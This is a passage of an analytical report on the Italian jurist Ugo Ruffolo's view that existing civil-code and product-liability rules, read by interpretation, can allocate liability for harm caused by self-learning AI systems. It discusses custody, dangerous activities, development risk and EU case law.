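# Ugo Ruffolo's argument that existing Italian civil-code liability rules can govern AI harms

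## The liability rules Ruffolo starts from, 1804 to 2017

Ugo Ruffolo (born 1942) is an Italian private-law scholar and practising lawyer. Since 2017 he has argued that Italian law can already deal with most of the harm that artificial intelligence causes, provided that judges read the existing rules on civil liability in a new way. Those rules determine when one person must compensate another for harm outside a contract. They are hard to apply to self-learning systems, whose behaviour keeps changing in response to new data and situations after their makers have finished with them. A self-learning car or diagnostic program can injure someone even though nobody programmed the harmful step or obviously did anything wrong. Some lawyers concluded that legislatures would have to write new liability rules, but Ruffolo wants only limited additions to the existing ones.

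Ruffolo was full professor of civil law and of communication law at the University of Bologna, where he now teaches a course on AI and law as an adjunct, according to Bologna Business School's *Ugo Ruffolo*. The curriculum vitae on the University of Bologna's *Ugo Ruffolo* page also lists earlier posts in Calabria, Perugia and Rome, and a law firm with offices in three cities. Two of his older books bear on the AI argument. *La responsabilità vicaria* (1976) proposed a single reading of the code articles on harm caused by employees, things, animals and dangerous activities. The topics of *La tutela individuale e collettiva del consumatore* (1979) included the French idea that a manufacturer can be liable for a thing no longer in its possession. He had been working on these articles for four decades when he turned to AI.

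His main writings on AI liability are these:

- 2017: *Per i fondamenti di un diritto della robotica self-learning*, the opening chapter of a book he edited. It already contained the idea of "algorithm liability", his term for the direct liability to victims of whoever created a self-learning algorithm.
- 2019: *Intelligenza Artificiale, machine learning e responsabilità da algoritmo*, an article in the journal *Giurisprudenza italiana*.
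- 2020: *Le responsabilità da artificial intelligence, algoritmo e smart product*, in a larger collection on AI, law and ethics.
- 2021: *Le responsabilità da produzione e gestione di Intelligenza Artificiale self-learning*, in a volume of lectures that also has chapters by him on autonomous vehicles and electronic personhood.
- 2022: *Artificial Intelligence e responsabilità. «Persona elettronica» e teoria dell'illecito*, a long chapter for the research foundation Astrid and the fullest statement of the argument used here.

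*Diritto dell'intelligenza artificiale. Vol. 1* (Ruffolo and Amidei, 2024) covers liability, contract, regulation and autonomous vehicles. The Rome university Luiss presented the book and its companion volume in March 2025 at the event *Intelligenza artificiale tra diritto e mercato* (2025). Ruffolo also published two journal articles in 2025, on generative AI and on the EU's AI Act, which this report draws on only through quotations in Mantovani's *Intelligenza artificiale e tutela dei diritti fondamentali nella prospettiva europea* (2025).

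### Interpretation before legislation

Ruffolo opens the 2022 chapter by asking whether AI calls for a revolution in legislation or an evolution in interpretation. He answers that lawyers in continental Europe treat a civil code as complete in principle, so a judge who finds no rule for a case must derive one from the existing rules. The judge can read a provision literally, logically or in the light of the whole system, and can then turn to analogy, general principles and the constitution. Under art. 12 of the provisions that precede the Italian civil code, a judge without a precise rule looks to the rules on similar cases and, if doubt remains, to the general principles of the legal order.

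Ruffolo infers from this that people overestimate the gaps in the law. He argues that many supposed gaps close when the code is interpreted properly, and that others reflect a legislature's deliberate choice not to regulate. The second point helps him less than he suggests, because a deliberate gap does not help the injured person, and he gives no test for distinguishing one from an oversight.

He also has two practical reasons for caution. First, in a tightly connected code, an unnecessary new rule changes how lawyers read the rules around it, sometimes in ways its drafters never foresaw. Second, old and new technology overlap for a long time. Autonomous cars will share the road with human drivers for years, and the old law will still govern much of what happens then, whatever legislatures do. In one of the 2025 articles that Mantovani quotes, Ruffolo adds that lawmakers struggle to keep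 up with AI.

Ruffolo argues that legislation should mainly set technical standards for each sector, and he favours certification at least for high-risk systems. He would leave compensation to the general law of contract and civil liability, together with product liability and consumer protection, though he accepts that product liability may need specific additions or clarifications. His thesis is therefore a presumption against new liability rules that can be rebutted case by case.

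Ruffolo's view had some official support. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics had leaned towards new legislation, but in 2019 an expert group at Italy's Ministry of Economic Development thought new laws unnecessary because art. 2050 of the civil code, on dangerous activities, could apply. Zolea and De Blasio (2025) report in *Rapport italien* that, as of June 2025, Italy had no special rule on liability for AI and relied on the civil code and product liability. They are less sure that these rules are enough. They list possible adaptations, including compulsory insurance, wider strict liability and a reversed burden of proof, and report that Italian scholars are divided between stretching the existing rules, adapting them and writing new ones.

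A more technical objection concerns analogy, which extends a rule to a case it does not cover because the same reason (*eadem ratio*) applies. Art. 14 of the same preliminary provisions forbids analogy from exceptional rules. If fault is the normal basis of liability and everything else is an exception, judges cannot use analogy to apply many of Ruffolo's rules to AI. He replies that Italian tort law has shifted its focus from the wrongdoer's state of mind to the unjust harm, so the stricter rules are open to analogy in principle. Giovanni Maria Riccio, writing in The Cardozo Electronic Law Bulletin (2025), also calls these rules special rather than exceptional, though he cites two well-known civil lawyers, Pietro Rescigno and Massimo Franzoni, for the opposite view. The dispute matters less for Ruffolo's main rules, because a robot is a "thing" and running one is an "activity" in the ordinary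 sense of those words. A judge would need analogy to treat AI as an animal or an employee.

### What each rule provides

Most of the rules are in arts. 2043 to 2054 of the 1942 civil code. Product liability came later, from Directive 85/374/EEC of 1985, and is now in arts. 114 and following of the Consumer Code. Several of these rules impose strict liability, which requires the defendant to compensate the victim without proof of fault. Under two of them, the defendant avoids liability only if the harm resulted from a "fortuitous event" (*caso fortuito*), an outside cause that was unforeseeable and unavoidable.

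| Rule | Who pays | What the victim proves | What frees the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 2043, fault | The person at fault | Intent or negligence, unjust harm, causation | A gap in the victim's proof, or a justification such as self-defence |
| Art. 2047, persons lacking capacity | Whoever has a duty to supervise them | Harm from the act of the person under supervision | Proof that the supervisor could not have prevented the act |
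| Art. 2048, minors and pupils | Parents or guardians living with the minor; teachers during supervision | The minor's or pupil's unlawful act, and harm | Proof that they could not have prevented the act |
| Art. 2049, employees | The employer or principal | The worker's unlawful act in the course of assigned tasks, and harm | No exonerating proof in the article |
| Art. 2050, dangerous activities | Whoever carries on the activity | That the activity is dangerous and caused the harm | Proof of having taken all measures suited to avoiding the harm |
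| Art. 2051, things in custody | The keeper, meaning the person with effective control | That the thing caused the harm and the defendant kept it | A fortuitous event |
| Art. 2052, animals | The owner, or whoever is using the animal | That the animal caused the harm, even if lost or escaped | A fortuitous event |
| Art. 2054, vehicles | The driver, and jointly the owner | That the vehicle in traffic caused the harm | Driver: having done everything possible to avoid it. Owner: use against the owner's will |
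| Product liability | The producer | Defect, harm and the link between them | The defences in art. 118 of the Consumer Code, including development risk |

Fault under art. 2043 can be general (carelessness, imprudence, lack of skill) or the breach of a specific rule. Zolea and De Blasio give AI examples of both: failing to update the software an AI system needs is negligent, and using a high-risk system without the precautions in the AI Act breaches a specific rule. To decide causation, Italian judges mostly ask whether the conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Fault works tolerably well when someone has made a mistake, but it helps the victim little when a system has learned something harmful and everyone around it behaved reasonably. This is why Ruffolo's argument relies so heavily on the stricter rules.

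The dangerous activities rule has the least settled meaning. One school treats it as a form of fault liability in which the law presumes negligence unless the defendant disproves it. Most scholars, according to Riccio, regard it as strict liability. He thinks the label matters less than what the defendant has to prove, and the courts demand a lot. They still use the language of fault, but they often free a defendant only when something external has broken the causal link, which is very nearly a fortuitous event. In a 2023 judgment (no. 11975), the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, held that defendants must show they used every care or measure to prevent the harm, and that obeying the law and using ordinary prudence is not enough.

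Art. 2054 has a further provision that matters for autonomous cars. Driver and owner answer in every case for harm from construction defects or poor maintenance, so the proofs in the table do not help them there. (The provision is in the fourth paragraph of the article; the 2022 chapter gives it as the second.)

Product liability is narrower than the AI debate might suggest. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people may legitimately expect, given how the producer presented it, its foreseeable uses and when it went on the market. The regime covers death and personal injury, but it covers property damage only above €387 and only to property of a type normally meant for private use. Under the 1985 regime, a producer is not liable for development risk, meaning a defect that it proves nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available when the product went on the market.

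### From the Code Napoléon to the 1942 code

Ruffolo cites history as proof that his method works. The French civil code of 1804, the Code Napoléon, was the model for much of continental Europe. Its drafters lived in a farming society, where the working property most likely to behave unpredictably was a horse or an ox, and they gave animals a separate article, art. 1385. The owner or user was liable for harm the animal did, whether it was in their keeping or had strayed or escaped. Art. 1384 mentioned inanimate things only in passing, as things "que l'on a sous sa garde" (that one has in one's keeping).

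A 2016 reform renumbered art. 1384 as art. 1242 and art. 1385 as art. 1243. Ruffolo makes two citation errors, neither of which affects his argument. He gives art. 1242 as the new number for both articles, which is correct only for the rule on things. He also cites an "art. 1386-bis" on persons of diminished capacity as part of the original code, but the 1804 code had no such article. Belgium added one with that number to its own version in the 1930s.

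For most of the nineteenth century the phrase about things had little effect. French judges began to apply it when steam engines and factories injured people in accidents that nobody could trace to a particular person's carelessness. In the *Teffaine* case of 1896, a tugboat's engine had exploded because of a construction defect and killed a man. The Court of Cassation in Paris held the owner liable, even if the owner could prove that the defect was hidden or that the builder was to blame. In *Jand'heur* (1930), about a lorry that had injured a girl, the court replaced the presumption of fault with a presumption of liability, so a keeper could no longer avoid liability by showing due care.

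In Ruffolo's account of the same development, interpreters first separated the "act of the thing" from the conduct of its keeper. They applied the idea to things that move by themselves, by analogy with animals, and then to inert things that become harmful through the activity in which people use them. Eventually they extended it even to a stick or gun in someone's hand, which ordinary fault rules had covered. French scholars also distinguished the keeper of a thing's structure from the keeper of its behaviour, which allowed victims to sue a manufacturer as keeper of the structure before any product liability statute existed.

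Italy's previous civil code had copied the French phrase in art. 1153, but Italian lawyers were slow to read it as strict liability. They continued to presume fault and understood the fortuitous event as mere absence of fault. The 1942 code then gave liability for things a full article, art. 2051, worded like the animal rule, and added arts. 2050 and 2054 for dangerous activities and vehicles. Ruffolo argues that because the drafters extended to unintelligent things a formula first made for intelligent ones, it should suit things that have now become intelligent even better, though he rejects the animal rule itself for AI. He concludes more generally that adaptation over two centuries came almost always through interpretation, and that product liability was the only significant legislative innovation.

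The French history supports Ruffolo well. Courts applied a few words from 1804 to the accidents of the machine age, and *Teffaine* is close to the AI problem because it involved a hidden flaw in a machine that its owner had no way of spotting. But Parliament also legislated for both workplace and road accidents after the courts had stretched the old text. It passed a separate compensation scheme for accidents at work in 1898, two years after *Teffaine*, and a statute for victims of road accidents, the *loi Badinter*, in 1985.

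The Italian history is harder to use in support of Ruffolo's argument. He presents arts. 2050 and 2054 as codifying results that interpreters had already reached. Riccio, however, points out that the official report on the 1942 code called the treatment of dangerous activities its "vera innovazione" (real innovation), and he finds no earlier model in the French or German codes. The drafters drew on a road-traffic statute of 1933. Italian scholars before 1942 had not examined the concept of a dangerous activity, and art. 2050 appeared only in the final draft. The drafters rejected strict liability for fear of discouraging enterprise. On this evidence, art. 2050, on which Ruffolo later relies most for high-risk AI, exists because a legislature decided that the old rules were not enough. Ruffolo himself says the legislature had to act because Italian interpreters had lagged behind the French.

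Italian case law after 1942 is better evidence for Ruffolo's argument. Courts at first applied art. 2050 mainly to activities that already needed a police licence, such as making explosives, using toxic gases or storing mineral oils. From the 1950s they applied it to other activities as well, though its text never changed. So once an openly worded rule exists, courts can extend it well beyond its original uses through interpretation.

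Ruffolo concedes that the 1985 product liability directive was new law. Yet Fusaro (2025) reports that Italian courts often preferred to decide product cases under arts. 2050 and 2051, treating a defect in the product as a danger in the activity or in the thing. Ruffolo's argument relies on this kind of flexibility. Fusaro finds the result somewhat at odds with the purpose of those articles, and adds that AI now puts the 1985 regime itself under strain. Similarly, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Direttiva UE 2024/2853* (2024), the old directive had been effective but needed revision because of new technologies, including AI, and the meaning of "product" had become a particular source of legal uncertainty. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, a conclusion Ruffolo had to reach by interpretation.

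## Producers and algorithm authors: product liability and dangerous activities

Whether software counts as a product matters to Ruffolo because his most distinctive idea, algorithm liability, concerns something even less tangible. An algorithm is a formula or the description of a procedure. Someone who sells a carmaker a formula or a drawing is not normally liable to people injured by the car. Those people sue the carmaker, which may then have a contract claim against its supplier. In *Artificial Intelligence e responsabilità*, Ruffolo argues that a self-learning algorithm's author should be directly liable to victims.

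### The algorithm as a component

Ruffolo argues that a self-learning algorithm is a component in its own right, distinct from the software around it and from the car or robot that runs the software. The algorithm lets a product change its own behaviour with experience, so it shapes the product both at sale and afterwards. Without it, the product would work quite differently or not at all. Because the Consumer Code treats the maker of a defective component as a producer, he concludes that the algorithm's author is a producer too, as is anyone who writes other code that steers the product's behaviour.

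The 1985 regime covers electricity, so a product need not be tangible, and some Italian scholars already class software as a product. In 2021, however, the EU's Court of Justice held (C-65/20) that incorrect health advice printed in a newspaper was a service and did not make the newspaper a defective product. An algorithm that drives a car is easy to distinguish from that advice because it controls the machine, but a diagnostic program that only advises a doctor is closer to the newspaper case.

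If the theory holds, the victim gains another defendant, and the manufacturer of the finished product remains liable. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro (2020), in *Le intelligenze artificiali tra responsabilità civile e sicurezza sociale*, explains that under art. 2055 of the civil code, everyone responsible for the same harm owes the victim the full amount, even if they acted separately and are liable under different rules. They then divide the cost among themselves according to risk, fault and consequences, or equally in case of doubt. The victim of an AI failure therefore does not have to work out which of several companies caused it. Bonamini (2026), in *Criteri di rischio e regole di responsabilità nell'utilizzo dell'intelligenza artificiale*, cites a 2025 case in which a federal court in Florida attributed 33% of the harm from a crash to Tesla's Autopilot. On similar facts, an Italian victim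 could claim the whole sum from the manufacturer.

The theory is weakest where the algorithm's author had little to do with the finished product. Under art. 118 of the Consumer Code, a component maker is not liable if the defect is due entirely to the design of the larger product or to its manufacturer's instructions. If someone wrote a general-purpose learning method and another company then trained it for a use the author never considered, the author would rely on that defence. Ruffolo does not address this defence when he sets out the theory.

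### The missing block as a defect

A producer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. This defence seems to cover a robot that learned something harmful two years later. Ruffolo argues that whoever gives a machine the capacity to learn should also build in limits that its learning cannot override. In his view, a product without those limits is already defective when it enters circulation, whatever it learns afterwards.

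Ruffolo compares the blocks to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and speaks of an "ethical machine", but he wants them to stop the machine from breaking the law, and he leaves out contested moral choices because legal rules are more certain. This is true of a speed limit but much less true of the duty to drive with reasonable care, which a programmer cannot simply copy into code. He also wants the blocks to prevent algorithmic discrimination. However, product liability does not cover the loss of a job opportunity, so a biased hiring program could be defective in his sense without entitling a rejected applicant to compensation under that regime.

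Procida Mirabelli di Lauro accepts the missing-block idea and extends it. He argues that a block that fails is also a defect, even when a hacker caused the failure, and that the machine's abnormal and harmful behaviour is enough to show that a block was missing or did not work. This would help claimants with proof, where Italian product claims often fail. The Court of Cassation has usually demanded separate proof of a defect, although in a 2007 judgment (no. 20985) it accepted evidence that normal use had produced abnormal results. In a 2017 hepatitis B vaccine case (C-621/15), the Court of Justice allowed judges to infer both defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even though medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro wants the same approach for AI because even a neural network's developers may be unable to explain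 its behaviour.

Defectiveness depends on legitimate expectations of safety, and nobody can legitimately expect a diagnostic system never to miss a tumour. If every harmful error proved that a block was missing, the defect requirement would mean almost nothing. Ruffolo's narrower version of the argument avoids this problem, but the victim must then show what block the producer should have installed.

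### When AI makes an activity dangerous

The dangerous activities rule does not require a defect. Italian courts have traditionally treated car manufacturing and medicine as not dangerous, but Ruffolo thinks AI can change that classification. He points to blood transfusions and blood products, which the courts began to treat as dangerous during the HIV/AIDS epidemic. He sees the same shift happening with surgical robots and with automated radiology, where the system gives the doctor a reliable answer without explaining it.

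Art. 2050 can apply to manufacturers as well as to people who operate machines. According to Ruffolo, the courts apply it when the danger of making a product carries over into the product itself. His oldest example is gas cylinders, and he also lists fireworks, medical devices, medicines and blood products. He gives particular weight to the Court of Cassation's judgment no. 26516 of 2009 on harm from smoking. The court treated the production and sale of tobacco as a dangerous activity because tobacco is used only for smoking and its composition makes it potentially harmful to health.

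These precedents establish that producers can be liable under art. 2050. They apply less clearly to AI, because a gas cylinder or an infected blood product is dangerous in an obvious physical way and a learning system often is not. Ruffolo therefore bases his case for calling AI dangerous on what he calls asymmetric danger, where a technology reduces harm overall but increases it in particular situations. His example is the self-driving car, which he says makes driving up to 90% safer but is more dangerous to a pedestrian who crosses away from the marked crossing.

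Evidence so far supports the first half of the example. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026), or 841 fewer over 271 million miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found a smaller advantage on a different measure. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

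The second half has not held up, at least for Waymo. Loupia reports that the company's advantage is larger for pedestrians and cyclists. The figures do not separate out people who cross away from a crossing, so the effect on them is not settled, but the finding makes them a poor example of a group that automation puts at greater risk.

Asymmetry is also a doubtful test in principle. Most safety devices shift some risk. Early airbags saved many adults and killed some children, but few lawyers would conclude that fitting them was a dangerous activity. If extra risk to a small group were enough to make an activity dangerous, the maker of a much safer car could face a stricter rule than the maker of an ordinary one. Ruffolo seems uneasy about this himself. He says that economic analysis favours leaving carmakers' strict liability as it is, and he hints that the makers of the most automated cars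 should perhaps not be the ones to pay into any industry compensation fund. Asymmetric danger is a more persuasive test where the extra risk is severe and the people who bear it get none of the benefit.

In a footnote, Ruffolo notes that Salanitro (2020) and Lepore (2021) oppose using art. 2050 for AI, but he does not answer them there. He also lists Procida Mirabelli di Lauro as a critic for calling art. 2050 a disappointing text, which is a little misleading. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro objects to the drafting, which seeks a middle way between fault and strict liability. He thinks the rule suits dangerous AI much better than product liability does, because legislators designed the 1985 product liability regime for mass-produced household goods that stay the same after sale. Two identical robots can behave quite differently after a year of different experience, without either having a defect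 in the ordinary sense. He also sees an advantage over German law, where each new form of liability for danger needs its own statute.

### Development risk and suitable measures

Ruffolo's most original use of art. 2050 concerns the development-risk defence, which protects producers from liability for undiscoverable defects. The defence could excuse AI producers from a great deal of liability. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro thinks that applying it generally to smart products would leave their makers with no liability.

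Ruffolo argues that the undiscoverability of a defect, which excuses the producer under product liability, also helps to make it liable for dangerous activities. Where technology advances faster than products wear out, many units remain in use after better knowledge has exposed their flaws. A producer in such a field knows that some of its products will probably turn out to have defects it cannot yet identify. A high rate of such defects means a high potential for harm, which makes an activity dangerous under art. 2050. He adds that the arrival of a safer new model can be a sign of danger if older ones are still lawfully in circulation.

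However, a defendant can also avoid liability under art. 2050 by proving that it took all suitable measures. Ruffolo says that a judge must assess those measures by the knowledge and technology available when the producer made or marketed the product. If nobody could have known about the defect then, it is hard to see what measure against it the producer failed to take. On this reading, a careful producer would often avoid liability under art. 2050 for much the same reason as under product liability.

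Ruffolo's partial answer is that the measures must address the general danger of the activity, and the producer cannot defend itself merely by saying that the particular accident was unforeseeable. A company that expects unknown defects could, for example, be required to monitor its products and keep a means of switching them off. If it skips such precautions, Ruffolo would make it pay even for unforeseeable harm that the precautions would not have prevented. This gives producers a strong incentive to take precautions, but it shifts development risk only to those who neglect them, so the victim of a careful producer still receives no compensation.

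Courts apply art. 2050 more strictly than Ruffolo's own test would, usually accepting only an outside cause as a defence. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro reports that judges often treat the accident itself as proof that the measures were inadequate. He also cites the view that the development-risk defence is incompatible with art. 2050. Bonamini lists two 2025 Court of Cassation judgments (nos. 8224 and 21919) that again describe the liability as strict. But Bonamini also draws on Pietro Trimarchi, a leading theorist of strict liability, who sees art. 2050 as covering avoidable risk, meaning risk that existing safety technology could have prevented. On that reading, a careful AI producer would again escape liability. Ruffolo's claim that art. 2050 closes the development-risk gap therefore depends on judges continuing to apply the rule more strictly than Ruffolo says they should.

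### Two claims for one injury

Art. 2050 helps a victim only if product liability does not exclude it. Ruffolo argues for concurrence of claims, so that an injured person can rely on either rule or both. This matters in practice because a product liability claim expires after three years and an ordinary tort claim after five, and the two rules also differ on what each side must prove. Under the Consumer Code, the product rules do not limit rights under other laws, and according to Procida Mirabelli di Lauro, the Court of Cassation consistently accepts concurrence.

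The obstacle is European. The 1985 directive also preserves victims' other rights, but the Court of Justice has read that promise narrowly.

| Ruling | Dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| C-52/00 (2002) | France had, among other things, added a condition to the development-risk defence | France broke EU law, because the directive fully harmonises the matters it covers |
| C-183/00 (2002) | A patient who caught hepatitis C from a transfusion relied on an older, more generous Spanish law | A state cannot keep a general regime with the same basis as the directive, but regimes with another basis, such as fault or hidden defects, survive |
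| C-402/03 (2006) | Danish customers fell ill after eating eggs and sued the shop | A state cannot make the supplier answer for the producer's strict liability, but can make it answer for the producer's fault |
| C-285/08 (2009) | A generator caught fire and damaged a French hospital's property | National law may apply the same kind of strict liability to business property, which the directive does not cover |
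| C-65/20 (2021) | A reader followed wrong health advice in an Austrian newspaper | The directive does not apply, and claims with another basis remain possible |

Ruffolo accuses his opponents of reading more into these rulings than they contain. In his view, the Court requires uniform rules only on defective products, not on general grounds of tort liability. It mentions fault and hidden defects only as examples, and art. 2050 has a different basis because it concerns danger and can apply to a product with no defect. He also argues that it would be absurd for the directive to exclude art. 2050 for private property, because consumers would then have less protection than businesses. If the same machine destroyed a family's furniture and a company's equipment, only the company could use art. 2050, since the directive does not cover business property.

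The absurdity is real, but it may not persuade the Court of Justice, which accepted in C-183/00 that the directive could reduce consumers' existing rights. The difference between danger and defect is a stronger argument. It works well for tobacco, because a cigarette made exactly as intended still harms the smoker, but badly for development risk, where the danger is the likelihood of hidden defects. A claim based on that danger still rests on defects, and the victim would recover damages that the directive's development-risk defence rules out. The directive allowed each state to abolish that defence and Italy kept it, so a producer could fairly object that an Italian judge who allowed the claim was undoing the legislature's choice.

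Ruffolo's two aims also conflict here. If liability under art. 2050 depends on whether the producer took proper precautions, it resembles fault-based liability, which the Court allows to survive, but it frees many careful producers from liability. If it is almost pure strict liability, it helps victims more but also looks more like the regime that the directive displaces.

### The AI Act's high-risk list

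When Ruffolo wrote, the EU's AI Act was still a 2021 proposal to require producers, developers and users of listed "high-risk" systems to take safety measures in advance. He predicted that this requirement would amount to a kind of legal recognition that making and using those systems is dangerous, which would bring them under art. 2050. Italian law offers some support for this reasoning. In the 2009 tobacco judgment, the court relied partly on how the legal system regarded tobacco. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro adds that Italy's data protection code once applied art. 2050 to unlawful data processing, which extended the rule beyond physical danger. But that code referred to art. 2050 expressly until the legislature removed the reference in 2018, whereas the AI Act contains no such reference.

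Writers who have seen the final Act disagree about the link. Bonamini largely confirms Ruffolo's prediction. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it permits high-risk systems if providers manage and monitor the risk. He sees the same logic in art. 2050, which allows a risky activity but makes whoever carries it on bear the cost. He would therefore apply art. 2050 to high-risk systems and ordinary fault liability to those with minimal risk. He says Salvi, Barcellona and Scognamiglio also favour art. 2050 for AI. Barcellona does so because AI systems operate in a standardised way, largely escape control, produce immediate and irreversible outputs, and keep changing as they learn, reasons that do not depend on the Act's list.

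Bonamini cites Albanese (2025) and Amato (2025) for the opposing view. Albanese would apply art. 2050 only where the activity is risky in itself, and treats a provider's neglect of the Act's risk-management duties as organisational fault under art. 2043. The two views lead to different results only when a provider has followed all the rules and the system still injures someone, which is the case Ruffolo most wants to cover. De Mari Casareto dal Verme (2024) also criticises the use of art. 2050. He accepts that a court may compare the "high-risk" and "dangerous" categories in a particular case, but rejects the idea that a high-risk system is automatically dangerous.

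Ruffolo has good reason to be cautious, because the Act's list serves a different purpose. Much of it concerns threats to fundamental rights, for example in recruitment, education and access to credit, where the typical harm is an unfair decision. His leading example, the car, also fits the list poorly. A car's AI safety component can count as high-risk, but the Act as adopted in 2024 leaves most of the detailed requirements for vehicles to the law on vehicle approval.

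The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An Italian judge can still find an AI activity dangerous, as courts did with gas cylinders and tobacco without any such list. But the judge cannot yet treat the Act's requirements as binding minimum precautions when deciding whether a producer took all suitable measures.

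## Trainers, keepers, owners and drivers: which analogies hold

Art. 2050 helps a victim only if a judge finds the activity dangerous, and many AI systems in everyday use are not dangerous. Ruffolo relies mainly on art. 2051, the custody rule, for people who handle a system after someone else has designed it. He applies it to whoever keeps or runs the system and to the trainer. His definition of a trainer includes anyone who exposes the system to experiences that shape its behaviour, even without meaning to teach it. He keeps art. 2050 for dangerous activities and ordinary fault liability under art. 2043 as a minimum.

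### Custody of a thing that acts by itself

Ruffolo's argument rests on the wording that art. 2051 shares with the animal rule, which already covered creatures that learn and act on their own. French lawyers first had self-moving things in mind, and a robot also fits that description better than the wet floors and potholes common in Italian case law today.

Italian courts have used similar ideas for decades. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro cites judgments, one from 1980, that refer to a thing's "dinamismo intrinseco" (intrinsic dynamism), and he considers art. 2051 the most suitable rule for software agents and the people who use them. In 2012 (no. 1769) the Court of Cassation held that under art. 2051 the victim need only show that the thing caused the harm, however well or badly the keeper supervised it. If nobody can establish why the thing behaved as it did, the keeper bears the loss. This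 greatly helps someone injured by a neural network whose developers cannot explain its decision.

The custody rule in art. 2051 fits trainers less well. Custody means effective control, and a company that trained a system and delivered it two years before an accident no longer has that control. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro suggests that a trainer can still be a keeper because the data it supplied determine what the machine does. This stretches custody from control of a thing to influence over its later conduct. Where training is a continuous, coordinated and dangerous activity, he would apply art. 2050, letting the victim plead both rules and the judge choose between them. Art. 2051 seems safe to apply to a trainer that still operates or updates the system, and to an owner who teaches a household robot bad habits. Against other trainers, the victim will probably have to prove that the activity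 was dangerous or that the trainer was at fault.

The victim also cannot sue the trainer as a producer. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro points out that, under the 1985 regime, a separate company that only trains the system provides a service. The victim must sue the manufacturer, which can then bring a contract claim against the trainer. In a 2011 case about a hospital in Besançon (C-495/10), however, the Court of Justice held that the directive does not cover service providers who use defective products. States may make them strictly liable, provided that the producer also remains open to a claim. Because the trainer is a service provider, the European objection to using art. 2050 against producers is much weaker when a victim uses art. 2050 or 2051 against a trainer.

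### Learned behaviour and the fortuitous event

A keeper might argue that behaviour the machine learned on its own was a fortuitous event, because nobody programmed or foresaw it and the owner of a sealed product could have done nothing about it. Ruffolo mentions the problem but leaves it open, saying only that the relationship between the two ideas would become clearer if AI made more activities dangerous.

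Existing law mostly supports holding the keeper liable for learned behaviour, which comes from the thing itself and not from outside, as a fortuitous event does. In *Teffaine*, the French tugboat case, a hidden defect in the engine did not free the owner from liability. It would also be strange for Italian courts to treat a thing's internal dynamism as a reason to apply art. 2051 and then accept the same dynamism as an excuse.

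The behaviour may also be foreseeable. De Mari Casareto dal Verme (2024), in *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità civile*, describes AI as a high-risk technology with an unavoidable, even "normal", rate of accidents. A keeper who knows that some errors will occur cannot easily call one of them unforeseeable just because its details were a surprise. Many systems also learn less after sale than the term "self-learning" suggests. Cerea, in *Responsabilità civile e sistemi “intelligenti”*, quotes a 2020 European Commission report which found that AI products, particularly in healthcare, normally stopped learning once their training had succeeded. If such a product later causes harm, the flaw was probably there on delivery, which makes the product look like the tugboat's engine.

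The keeper has a better case when an outsider changes the machine's behaviour, for instance by hacking it or feeding it false data, because a third party's act can be a fortuitous event. A keeper who had ignored a security update would probably lose, but one whose fully updated robot was compromised by a new kind of attack might win.

### Why Ruffolo rejects the animal rule

If the two articles are so alike, a court could treat an AI system as an animal. Ruffolo lists Costanza, and Santosuosso and Bottalico, among the scholars who have invoked art. 2052 for AI, at least by analogy. The German scholar Herbert Zech finds the comparison especially convincing for neural networks about as large as those of small animals. The Italian ministry experts, who relied mainly on art. 2050 in their 2019 proposals, called the animal analogy "non priva di fascino" (not without appeal). They liked that art.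 2052 makes either the owner or the current user liable, so someone who lent out a robot would not have to pay for harm it did while the borrower was using it for his own benefit.

Ruffolo accepts that art. 2052 is open to analogy in principle, but he gives two reasons why the analogy between animals and AI fails. First, animal intelligence, however limited, is general. An animal learns that fire burns and that heavy things fall, and it reacts sensibly to unfamiliar situations. He says AI will remain narrow until artificial general intelligence arrives. Second, the code has separate rules for living beings and for things, and a robot is a thing even if it moves by itself.

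The first reason works quite well against Zech. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that Cerea uses as an example, had several hundred thousand artificial neurons but could only label pictures. A honeybee has about a million neurons and can navigate, feed and defend itself. The reason is much weaker, however, when applied to current language models, which can write software, translate and discuss a medical scan. It is also unclear why a system's narrow abilities should matter to liability. A machine without common sense may be harder to predict than a dog, which is little reason to treat its keeper differently from the dog's owner.

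The second reason, which does not depend on technical progress, is that judges use analogy to fill gaps, and there is no gap if art. 2051 already covers the robot. Ruffolo says even this argument holds only while the law classes AI systems as goods, and not as persons or living beings. He cites a 2020 article by Drigo as a critique of the analogy. The article's title calls the analogy "evocative".

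Ruffolo's 2022 chapter repeats the proposal in his 2019 article to apply art. 2051 to trainers, together with art. 2050 where its conditions are met. Some of the confusion about his position may come from the 2019 article, which, as Procida Mirabelli di Lauro quotes it, described arts. 2051 and 2052 as a "disciplina omologa" (matching set of rules). A quick reader could take this as support for the animal rule in art. 2052.

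The choice between art. 2051 and art. 2052 rarely changes the result. Both rules impose strict liability with the same defence, and a borrower who takes control of a robot becomes its keeper under art. 2051, so the ministry experts would get the outcome they wanted anyway. The main difference is that art. 2052 expressly keeps the owner liable for lost or escaped animals. If a delivery robot lost contact and drove into traffic, its owner could argue under art. 2051 that he no longer had custody. A court would probably ask why he had lost control, but under art. 2052 the victim would not face that argument at all. But a victim who relies on art. 2052 must first persuade the judge to accept the analogy between robots and animals.

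### Minors, employees and digital employees

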